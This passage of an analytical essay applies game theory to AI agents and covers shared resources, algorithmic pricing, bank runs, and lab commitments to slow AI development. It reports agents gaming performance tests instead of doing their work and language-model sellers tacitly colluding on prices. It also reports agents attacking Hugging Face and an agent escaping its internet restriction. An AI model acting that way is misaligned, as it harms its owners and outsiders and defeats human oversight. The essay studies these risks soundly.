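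Changing the rule can remove the incentive to exaggerate. If three people share the heating and the assistant sets the temperature to the middle request, nobody gains by asking for anything but their favourite temperature. This works because everyone's wishes lie on a single scale. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that without such a restriction, if more than two outcomes are possible and no one person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting.

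Researchers have found the same difficulty in training AI systems. In 2025 Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single rater who gives strategic feedback can pull a chatbot far from what the raters as a group want. They also proved that removing the incentive to give such feedback can make the chatbot serve the group much worse. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2020, when they extended the paperclip game to a robot that helps several people. The people first do some of the work themselves, and the robot learns their preferences by watching. If their own work earns a large enough share of the total reward, they lose more than they gain by pretending to have different preferences.

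Escalating demands can also create a dilemma. If an office assistant handles urgent requests first, each employee gains by marking every request urgent, whatever the others do. When they all do this, nobody gets an answer sooner and the assistant can't tell which requests are real emergencies. An agreement to be honest wouldn't last without some penalty for breaking it.

Developers publish rules for handling conflicts among principals. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should generally trust Anthropic most, then businesses that build on Claude, then users. A business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should also be honest and considerate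 towards people it doesn't act for, such as the other side in a negotiation.

These rules can settle whose instructions take priority within one system, and they can reduce externalities by ruling out some ways of harming outsiders, but they do not determine which equilibrium occurs. An assistant that follows them perfectly still has to guess whether other assistants are about to withdraw their users' deposits, since withdrawing money is neither dishonest nor forbidden.

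### Many agents and one resource

Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which rival assistants make phantom restaurant bookings. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, while pricing algorithms treat the phantom bookings as real demand and raise prices.

We can't tell from the scenario whether honest booking would last if everyone tried it. Suppose a table is worth 10 to a user, and their assistant can make either one booking or several. These are the user's expected payoffs if cancelling is free.

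| Free cancellation | Others book once | Others make extra bookings |
|---|---|---|
| You book once | 9.5 | 4 |
| You make extra bookings | 9.9 | 7 |

Extra bookings are better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If an assistant that makes extra bookings pays a cancellation fee of 1, the second row falls to 8.9 and 6. Booking once is then the best response when others book once, but making extra bookings is still the best response when others make them. This is an assurance game, so a city full of phantom bookings could stay that way even though everyone would be better off without them. A fee of 4 would make booking once the only equilibrium, and so would a ban on deceptive bookings if every developer adopted it and the assistants obeyed.

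Experiments with language models have mostly studied fishing grounds and pastures. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that grows back unless they take too much. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the pool holds up to 100 units. Each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and what remains then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

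With five agents and a full pool, each can take 10 units a round indefinitely. An agent that takes everything the others leave gets 60 once and nothing afterwards. If there is always at least a five in six chance of another round, taking 10 each round is worth at least as much as taking 60, so restraint is an equilibrium. Emptying the pool is also an equilibrium, because an agent that holds back while the other four grab everything saves nothing for later. If the agents know which round is the last, restraint fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one, just as early bedtimes did for the woman with a known last night.

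Most groups of agents in the original study failed to preserve the resource, but that doesn't show which of these problems they had, or whether they had simply miscalculated. *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025) suggests that agents may overfish because they can't predict the long-term consequences. GovSim can give an agent a hint about what would happen to the resource if all the others took as much as it plans to. An agent that restrains itself only after this hint had probably misunderstood the resource, since one that understood it but distrusted the others would have no reason to change.

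*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' behaviour with a calculated equilibrium. Four copies of one model acted as households sharing an energy reserve. They could not communicate, and each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. Each night, every household fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, a total of 11. The reserve started half full, at 30 kilowatt-hours, the level at which it grows back fastest.

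The agents generally preserved the reserve when it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more each round, but they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replace only 9.17. The group needed to save less than 2 kilowatt-hours a round to preserve it, or about half a kilowatt-hour per household, and the agents could switch off some of their demand. Instead, over the first 12 rounds, they asked for 21 per cent more than the reserve could replace. The same agents suffered the resulting shortages, mostly in the second half of the run.

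Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, which they define as an avoidable bad outcome from independent choices. It doesn't fit the narrower definition of being stuck in the worse of two equilibria. They calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 per cent. They looked for only one approximate equilibrium at each level of patience. The agents therefore behaved like impatient households, or like patient ones that planned badly. With more reasoning, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 per cent, but the other two models, GPT and Grok, did not improve.

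In some shortages, no outcome suits everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a GovSim fishery and can write laws as short computer programs, then vote on them. A law can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that expelled members to save the rest, but almost never passed them. This is a conflict over who bears the loss, not a coordination failure, because the expelled agent would be worse off under the law than under some of the alternatives.

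### Prices set by algorithms

Sellers who let software set their prices face a dilemma in any single round. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms each sell a product that costs 1 to make. If they compete once, they charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. But if three firms charge 2.05, the fourth can charge 1.50 and earn 0.34, which leaves each of the others with 0.08.

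Repeating the pricing game adds equilibria. Suppose each firm in Lee's market charges 2.05 until somebody undercuts, and 1.33 from then on. This is an equilibrium if firms value the next round's profit at about 56 per cent or more of this round's. Always charging 1.33 is also an equilibrium. The firms earn more at 2.05, so for them ordinary competition is a coordination failure. Customers are better off at 1.33, but they are outside the game because they don't set prices.

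Lee had small language models set the prices and told them to maximise long-run profit. The models saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could not communicate. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent and a small DeepSeek model 24 per cent. GPT-5-nano captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

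High prices are a collusive equilibrium only if no seller can gain by undercutting. Gemini set the highest prices, but in settled mixed markets it responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. Its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found stronger evidence of collusion in 2020 with simpler learning programs, which punished a price cut and then returned to the high price. But other researchers have argued that some high prices among such programs appear only because the programs stopped exploring too soon. That would be a search failure, because a program that explored further would discover that it could gain by undercutting.

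Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how much AI sellers valued future profit. Two sellers told to maximise long-term profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. Two told to consider only immediate profit charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10 per cent more than it. Five sellers told to maximise long-term profit charged only 3 per cent more. The results for pairs fit the paper's model, in which the competitive price is always an equilibrium but high prices are one only if both sellers value future profit enough. Collusion is therefore a plausible explanation for the high prices, although the experiment did not show identical sellers settling on the competitive price in some runs and the high price in others.

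Lee reports that in German local markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Conventions, bank runs and herding

Language models can settle on different stable conventions without central direction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and did not know they belonged to a group. In three of the four models tested, which are now old, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds.

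The groups preferred some letters even when a single agent tested alone showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to overturn a convention, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without them.

This is direct evidence of several equilibria, but not of a coordination failure, because every letter had the same payoff. Testing whether agents get stuck in a worse convention requires conventions with unequal payoffs. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) does this with a stag hunt for ten agents. An agent that hunts hare always gets 12. An agent that hunts stag gets 20 if all ten do, and nothing otherwise. If the agents choose independently, each should hunt stag only if it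 is at least 94 per cent sure that each of the others will.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors for 12 rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank holds little cash, so it has to sell assets at a loss to pay depositors who withdraw. Staying is better if nobody else withdraws, but if everybody tries to withdraw, the bank becomes insolvent in the third round and depositors who have not yet withdrawn recover only about 70 to 80 per cent of their deposits. The game therefore has a good equilibrium, in which everybody stays, and a bad one, in which everybody tries to withdraw.

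The bank failed in 77 per cent of runs. With four of the seven models it failed all five times, while with a DeepSeek model it survived every time. But these failures may not all have been panics. Each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew lots to decide who withdrew. The bank can survive losing about 56 per cent of its deposits. If every depositor reports just a 7 per cent chance of withdrawing in each round, about 58 per cent of them will have left by the end, and the bank will probably fail without anyone having panicked. The instructions also mentioned that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of danger. However, the average probability climbed towards 53 per cent over the rounds, as it would if depositors were reacting to each other.

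The same models did much better at crowdfunding, where a project needed pledges from 14 of 15 backers and launched in 77 per cent of runs. Crowdfunding also has a bad equilibrium, in which nobody pledges because a lone pledge achieves nothing. But if the project fails to launch, backers get their pledges back and lose only 3 per cent interest for each round of waiting, so misjudging what the others will do costs much less than in a bank run.

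Other simulations use language models to stand in for human depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used Silicon Valley Bank's figures to calculate one equilibrium in which 24 per cent of depositors withdraw and another in which they all do. In their simulation, 81 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35 per cent of insured ones. However, they wrote part of the bank's decline into the scenario to match the events of 2023, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether AI depositors would start a run themselves.

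Herding in financial markets can look like a bank run but have a different cause. In the classic experiments, traders act one after another, each with some private information. A trader may ignore that information and copy the earlier trades because they seem to reveal more. The earlier trades change what the trader believes about an asset, whereas in a bank run other people's withdrawals change how much a depositor will get by waiting. Copying can lead a crowd to the wrong conclusion even when there is only one equilibrium.

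Language models herd less than people in at least one experiment. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), Hansen and Lee found that the models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. When explicitly guided to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when copying was profitable, but they also copied more often when it wasn't. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated market of up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and created self-fulfilling bubbles. It also reports that models copy analysts' ratings when they see them, and that nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in live markets.

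### Copies of one model

Millions of people, some with opposing interests, may rely on copies of the same model. If a thousand depositors use one model, each copy tries to protect a different account. The copies are therefore separate players in a game rather than a single optimiser, but their choices are no longer independent because they reason alike.

Suppose each of the 75 patient depositors at Diamond's bank has an assistant that wrongly withdraws 10 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 7 or 8 patient depositors withdraw along with the 25 who need their money, far below the 56 withdrawals at which withdrawing becomes the better choice. If the assistants are copies that misread the same news in the same way, then nine times out of ten nobody makes a mistake, and one time in ten all 75 withdraw and the bank fails. The average number of mistakes is the same in both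 cases, and so is the error rate measured by testing one assistant at a time.

Thinking alike can also help. If both tired rowers use copies that are certain to make the same choice, either both row and get 3, or both rest and get 2. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to row, because its choice would be evidence of what the other will do without causing it. The owners can also undo the effect, since each gains by telling his own copy to rest, and changing the instructions greatly altered what models did in the AI race game. Other situations require the players to make different choices. Two identical copies that meet at a narrow bridge will both go or both wait unless something distinguishes them, such as a random number or a rule about who came from the left.

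Using different models is not always safer or more competitive. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a simpler learning program barely colluded, while a large and a small language model kept prices almost as high as two of equal size. In Lee's markets, mixing models had no significant effect on average, although adding Gemini tended to raise profits and adding Claude tended to lower them. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling. Fu and colleagues used a single model in each run, so their results do not show whether one model that withdraws readily could make a bank fail when the other depositors' models do not.

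## Can the amount of AI misbehaviour itself be self-fulfilling?

An AI agent that games its performance tests instead of doing its job wastes its owner's money. It can also harm other firms, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such harm makes useful work less worthwhile for other firms' agents, those agents may misbehave because they expect others to. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, shows that an economy can then have two equilibria, one with little misbehaviour and one with a great deal.

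### The agent's choice

The economy contains very many identical firms, each too small to affect wages or risks alone. Each firm has AI capacity A, which its AI agent splits between useful work a and diversion b, so a = A − b. In Pinter's running example, a software company's coding agent spends some of its computing time on passing evaluations without delivering the software its owner wants. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't dictate how it uses the capacity. Diversion is therefore a failure of direct alignment, and any harm it causes other firms is an externality in addition to that failure.

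Once the agent has chosen, the owner hires workers and the firm produces. A common loss may then strike the whole economy, leaving only a fraction ρ of output. The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b).

- Π(A − b) is the firm's profit before any common loss, which depends on its useful AI work and on wages.
- X is total diversion by all the agents.
- m(X) is the share of profit that a firm can expect to keep. It equals 1 − q(X) + ρq(X), where q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX) is the probability of a common loss and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.
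- f(b) is the agent's proxy score, its reward for apparent achievements such as passing a test. It equals ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight on the score and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it.

An agent that diverts some of its capacity stops where a little more useful work is worth exactly as much to it as a little more diversion:

m(X)·γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here Y is output, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1 per cent. At the going wage, γY/a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work.

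### Price discipline and risk feedback

Suppose agents everywhere begin to divert more. Firms with less useful AI work want fewer workers, so wages fall until everybody has a job again. Total profit falls, but an extra unit of useful work now adds more to profit, because that work is scarcer and the workers who go with it are cheaper. Pinter calls this effect price discipline because it pushes agents back towards useful work. In the example below, halving useful work raises the value of an extra unit by 74 per cent. The rise would still be 59 per cent if wages stayed the same, so most of it comes from diminishing returns within each firm.

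Risk feedback has the opposite effect. More diversion makes a common loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of any extra profit. The loss doesn't affect the proxy score, because a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses the income later. Diversion therefore becomes more attractive compared with useful work.

If the probability of a loss is fixed, there is no risk feedback and only one equilibrium. As b rises, the left side of the agent's condition rises and the right side falls, so they can be equal only once. If they are never equal, the only equilibrium is for the agents to divert nothing.

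If the probability depends on total diversion, m(X) falls as the agents divert more. The left side can then fall for a while before scarcity pushes it up again, and it may equal the right side more than once. Pinter proves that there can be up to three equilibria. As in Cooper and John's model, this requires agents, at some point, to match a rise in expected diversion at least one for one. That can't happen if

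ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀)/(4(1 − γ)) < 1,

so an economy that meets this condition has a single equilibrium.

### An economy with three equilibria

One of Pinter's examples sets A = 1, γ = 0.2, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. Workers receive 40 per cent of output, and output is 1 if nobody diverts. The left side of the condition above is 1.7, so the condition doesn't rule out multiple equilibria, and the example has three.

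| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit a firm expects to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Extra profit per unit of useful work, before any loss | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| The same, allowing for the risk of loss | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

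Price discipline is strong in the high-diversion equilibrium, where an extra unit of useful work adds five times as much to profit as it does in the low-diversion equilibrium. But firms expect to keep only 2 per cent of that profit, compared with 86 per cent in the low-diversion equilibrium, so the agents continue diverting.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. Agents who expect total diversion of 30 per cent divert 28 per cent, and agents who expect 40 per cent divert 42 per cent. If they keep revising their expectations to match the last outcome, diversion moves away from the middle until it reaches 3 or 87 per cent. Pinter uses this rule only to illustrate stability, and does not model how expectations would actually adjust.

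The high-diversion equilibrium is a coordination failure because both people and agents are worse off in it. People's expected consumption is 0.015, compared with 0.86 in the low-diversion equilibrium. The agents' objective, which counts both profit and the proxy score, is 0.06, compared with 0.52.

The low-diversion equilibrium has a smaller problem, an externality. If no agent diverted anything, each would reach 0.60 on its own objective. That outcome wouldn't last, because each unit of the first small diversion adds 0.23 to the proxy score and reduces profit by only 0.20. The agents would be in a dilemma even if they were sure of avoiding the worst equilibrium.

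An agent can also have a misaligned objective without acting on it. If ψ were 0.018, the first small amount of diversion would add only 0.18 to the score, so it would be an equilibrium for no agent to divert any capacity. It would also be an equilibrium for every agent to divert 79 per cent of its capacity. Heavy diversion is an equilibrium when ψ is above about 0.017, and the only equilibrium when ψ is above 0.027.

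### What a study of one firm would miss

A researcher who studies one firm and its agent has to take wages and the probability of a common loss as given. If ψ is 0.018, the researcher would find that the agent diverts nothing in a calm economy. In a troubled one, the same agent with the same objective would divert most of its capacity. The researcher couldn't tell from either result that the other was possible, just as someone who models a bank using data from a quiet year couldn't tell that a run was possible.

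The single-firm study would also underestimate the effect of a change that affects every agent, such as a flawed update to a widely used model. In the table's low-diversion equilibrium, a slight rise in ψ at every firm increases total diversion more than twice as much as it would if the risk of a loss stayed the same.

### Investment and verification

Pinter also lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install before the agents act. With one sector, they install too much, as long as risk feedback is less than one for one. Each owner ignores that when all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which harms everyone and encourages still more diversion. In one example, competing owners install a capacity of 1 when 0.86 would be best for people. This externality doesn't depend on a second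 equilibrium.

With two sectors, owners may install too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so software agents do more useful work. Device makers don't count this benefit when deciding how much capacity to install. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 per cent in the other. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off, so a charge on AI capacity there would do harm. Across the 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores that he tried, a small expansion of that sector made people better off in 25 but reduced total diversion in only 14. The reduction in total diversion disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

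Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't work. This lowers ψ and reduces diversion. But when every firm buys more verification, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. More verification with the same capacity may therefore cost more than it is worth. Without common risk, owners would already be buying slightly too much verification. When diversion creates common risk, moving a little money from capacity to verification makes people better off, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, and diversion and the risk of a loss both fall.

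### One controller for many firms

Suppose a single AI system directs the agents at every firm, and its objective still includes the proxy score. This lone optimiser takes account of two effects that separate agents ignore. Diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which is a reason to divert more, but it also endangers all their profits, which is a reason to divert less.

If the probability of a loss is fixed, only the effect on wages matters. When workers receive 40 per cent of output, the controller diverts as much as separate agents would if ψ were two-thirds higher. In the economy with three equilibria, the risk of a loss matters far more, and a controller of every firm would divert nothing. It would avoid both the coordination failure and the dilemma, even though its objective is no better than that of the agents it replaced.

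### How plausible is the high-diversion equilibrium?

Risk feedback depends on Pinter's assumption that agents value their firm's profit, discount it for the risk of an economy-wide loss, and also value a score that the loss doesn't affect. If the loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit, or if agents ignored the common risk, the feedback would vanish and there would be one equilibrium, though agents could still divert and cause harm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider the evidence on AI behaviour too thin to treat AI agents as standard economic decision-makers, and cite work that disputes whether language models have stable preferences.

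The example with three equilibria also uses extreme numbers. If agents divert 10 per cent of capacity, there is a 39 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of output. To find more plausible values, Pinter prompted versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, three times each, with a scenario in which 10,000 software firms use coding agents for a year. The central estimates were that agents would divert 1 to 6.5 per cent of capacity if there were no common risk, and that diverting 10 per cent would create a 0.5 to 2.5 per cent chance of a common loss, which would leave people with 80 to 90 per cent of their income.

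All twelve sets of answers imply a unique equilibrium, with diversion between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent. Risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points. The low diversion comes mostly from the language models' answers, which were inputs to the calculation. The calculation does show that, on these numbers, the feedback is far too weak to support a second equilibrium.

These answers are guesses by language models, and the models didn't all have the same behaviour in mind. Some described an agent manipulating tests inside one firm, and others described actions against shared systems. Pinter could also construct a case with three equilibria from values within the ranges one response gave, though none of the language models proposed that combination. If diverting 10 per cent created a 30 per cent chance of a loss that left people with 30 per cent of their income, agents might divert nothing, 8.5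 per cent or 28 per cent. The high-diversion equilibrium is therefore possible in theory, but there is no evidence yet that real economies are close to it. Pinter suggests measuring how real agents respond to reward rules and market prices, which would be a much better test.

### When the agents' objectives can change

Pinter keeps the agents' objective fixed, but competition may also favour some objectives over others. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), machines produce either consumer goods or more machines. If buyers can see exactly how each machine works, they pay less for those that make too many copies, and efficient production is stable. If buyers can't see this perfectly, machines that very slightly favour copying can spread, because the fall in their price is too small to offset their faster growth. Efficient equilibria still exist, but they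 are not stable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes a population of AI farmers that has both a good and a bad stable state. The farmers trade crops to make beer, which they can share with humans or invest in expansion. The population is stable when no farmer gives humans anything, and also when every farmer shares with humans and refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same rules. Expectations play no part, because farmers act on inherited rules and the types that expand fastest take over.

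Sharing is harder to establish than selfishness. If the sharers give away half their beer, selfish farmers grow faster once they exceed a third of the population, while sharers grow faster only once they exceed two-thirds. Repeated random changes therefore tend to leave the population selfish. Chassang also simulated 100 farms run by a language model, starting from three different sets of sharing rules. In all three, humans' share of the beer had fallen to about 6 per cent by the last 20 of 100 rounds. Rules that told farmers to share and to exclude others only while they were a large majority kept humans' share higher for longer.

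## What moves a group from a bad equilibrium to a better one?

In Pinter's example economy, a temporary effort could end heavy diversion permanently. When the weight on the proxy score is 0.023, agents may divert either 3 or 87 per cent of their capacity in equilibrium. If firms checked their agents' work strictly enough to push the weight below about 0.017, heavy diversion would no longer be an equilibrium. Agents who base their expectations on the last outcome would then divert little, and would settle at 3 per cent when firms relaxed the checks.

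A temporary subsidy can also move traders to a better equilibrium in the search for trading partners. Suppose nobody is searching, and a government starts to pay traders 0.15 per unit of effort. If each trader keeps choosing a best response to the latest average, average effort rises past 1/2 in the seventh round, to 0.64. The government can then stop paying, because effort will climb to 1 without the subsidy. In the game with a pure externality, a subsidy of 1 per unit raises everyone's effort from 1 to 2, which is best for the group. But everyone goes back to 1 as soon as the payments stop, so the government has to keep paying.

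A temporary push can fail even when a good equilibrium exists. The students who chose 7 while effort was free fell back soon after the cost returned, because a single low choice could spoil the result. The traders have more room for error because their average effort can fall from 0.64 to just above 1/2 and still recover.

### Changing what people expect

Diamond and Dybvig's main remedy for bank runs was deposit insurance. If a government guarantees 1.81 to everyone who leaves their money in Diamond's bank, a patient depositor gets 1.81 by waiting and 1.28 by withdrawing, whatever the others do. Only the 25 people who need their money early will withdraw it, so the bank pays the rest from its own investment and the government pays nothing. Besides changing expectations, the guarantee changes payoffs only in a run, which it prevents.

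The guarantee works only if depositors believe the government could pay. If 60 people withdrew anyway, the bank would have about 46 left for the 40 who waited, and the government would owe them another 26.

Insurance costs more when a bank is insolvent. The bank owes its depositors 90, but its loans are worth only 0.80 per unit lent, so it is 8 short even if everyone waits. Insurance still stops the run and avoids a receiver's losses, but the insurer has to pay the 8. Insured depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so governments usually limit the cover and supervise the banks.

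If a bank knew that exactly 25 people would need to withdraw, it could prevent a run without outside money by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Patient depositors would then know that enough money will remain to pay them 1.81 each, so they would have no reason to join a queue. But if 30 people turn out to need their money, five of them will go without.

A newspaper story can start a bank run, and a televised assurance that the bank is sound can help prevent one. Private letters to every depositor would work less well, because each depositor might fear that the others had not received one. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

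People can also make promises that take effect only if enough others join. Suppose each of Skyrms's hunters can sign a pledge to hunt stag that applies only if both sign. A hunter who signs alone still hunts hare and gets 3, so he risks nothing by signing. If both sign, they get 4 each and neither gains by breaking the pledge. The two tired rowers could sign a similar pledge to row, but each would then get 4 instead of 3 by breaking it, so their pledge works only if somebody enforces it.

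In larger groups, the number of signatures a pledge requires also matters. One person can block a pledge that needs everybody. If it needs only most people, each player in a dilemma would like to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

### How sure a developer has to be

In the AI race studied by Fernández Domingos and Han, how much confidence in a rival can help depends on the level of risk. Suppose again that each player chooses Safe or Unsafe development for the whole race, and that the maximum risk of a setback is p.

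| Maximum risk p | Safe or Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe or Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | Confidence needed to choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59 or 85.1 | 5.4 or 47.6 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.6 | 59 or 48.6 | 5.4 or 27.2 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 59 or 12.2 | 5.4 or 6.8 | 3% |

To get the figure for p = 0.6, let q be the chance that the rival chooses Safe. Choosing Safe is worth 59q + 5.4(1 − q), and choosing Unsafe is worth 48.6q + 27.2(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 0.68.

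A developer in this position already does best by choosing Safe if its rival does, so it needs evidence about the rival rather than better intentions. Even imperfect inspection can provide enough evidence. Suppose the developer thinks the rival is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe. It then expects 32 from Safe and 38 from Unsafe, and chooses Unsafe. Now suppose an inspector always clears a Safe rival and catches an Unsafe one 53 per cent of the time. A clean report raises the developer's confidence that the rival is Safe from 50 to 68 per cent, which is just enough for it to choose Safe too. If the inspector caught an Unsafe rival 80 per cent of the time, a clean report would raise that confidence to 83 per cent.

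At p = 0.3, a perfect inspector would not change this choice, because a developer who is certain that its rival is Safe gets 85 from Unsafe and only 59 from Safe. Evidence about the danger itself could help, since developers who came to believe p was 0.6 would no longer be in a dilemma.

These thresholds assume that players can't react to each other during the race and that they respond to the payoffs, but the volunteers in the experiment largely didn't respond to them.

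### When the payoffs have to change

Suppose p is 0.3 and a regulator fines any player who chooses Unsafe. The fine has to exceed 26 to make Safe the better choice against a rival who chooses Safe. If the fine is below 42, Unsafe is still the better choice against a rival who chooses Unsafe, so a fine between 26 and 42 only turns the dilemma into an assurance game. With a fine of 30, a player has to be 76 per cent sure that its rival will choose Safe before Safe becomes the better choice. A fine above 42 makes Safe the better choice whatever the rival does.

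The regulator also has to detect Unsafe development. If it catches only half of all cases, achieving even the smaller effect requires a fine above 52. A tax on risky development works the same way and has the same weakness, because somebody has to measure the risk and set the rate.

Liability makes a developer pay only after it has caused harm. A player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival is sure to win the race and has a 30 per cent chance of a setback, so damages would have to exceed 87 to deter this choice. But a setback wipes out everything the winner has earned, leaving nothing to pay damages with. The law would therefore have to make developers buy insurance in advance or hold money in reserve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability a vital tool but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

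The players could also sign a contract that fines either of them for choosing Unsafe. Each would then get 59 instead of 47.6. A court or some other outsider would have to enforce the contract, since either player could gain 26 by breaking it.

A merger removes the need for enforcement. One owner of both players would get 118 by keeping both Safe and only 95 by making both Unsafe. But the merged firm would face less competition for customers, and it would race too if the risk were low enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also value competition between AI companies because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

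### What AI developers promised in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They were worried about AI systems that could design their own successors. They argued that a pause by one lab would mostly change who was in the lead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for starting it, ending it and settling disputes.

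Their account fits an assurance game if labs can check on one another, and is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if they can't. They warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. The statement may have made rivals slightly more confident that Anthropic would match their restraint, but it didn't change anyone's payoffs. It also wasn't a conditional pledge like the hunters', because it set no trigger and gave other labs nothing to sign. There is no evidence that any developer slowed down in response.

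In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and senior staff at Google and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

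The statement could reasonably change beliefs about what people at rival labs want, but the employees were not promising anything on their companies' behalf. Their request would change payoffs only if governments acted on it, and no lab is known to have slowed down because of it.

OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer, for a different reason. It paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused again in September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also said it was pacing development partly because early evidence suggested its next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

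These pauses are the clearest change in a developer's speed in 2026. They followed evidence about OpenAI's own systems rather than a promise from a rival, and OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The incidents seem to have changed what OpenAI thought it stood to lose by continuing. The pauses were also limited. In September, OpenAI committed to stop only until it had closed the security gap and tested its defences further.

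That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside every leading AI company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He presented the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks.

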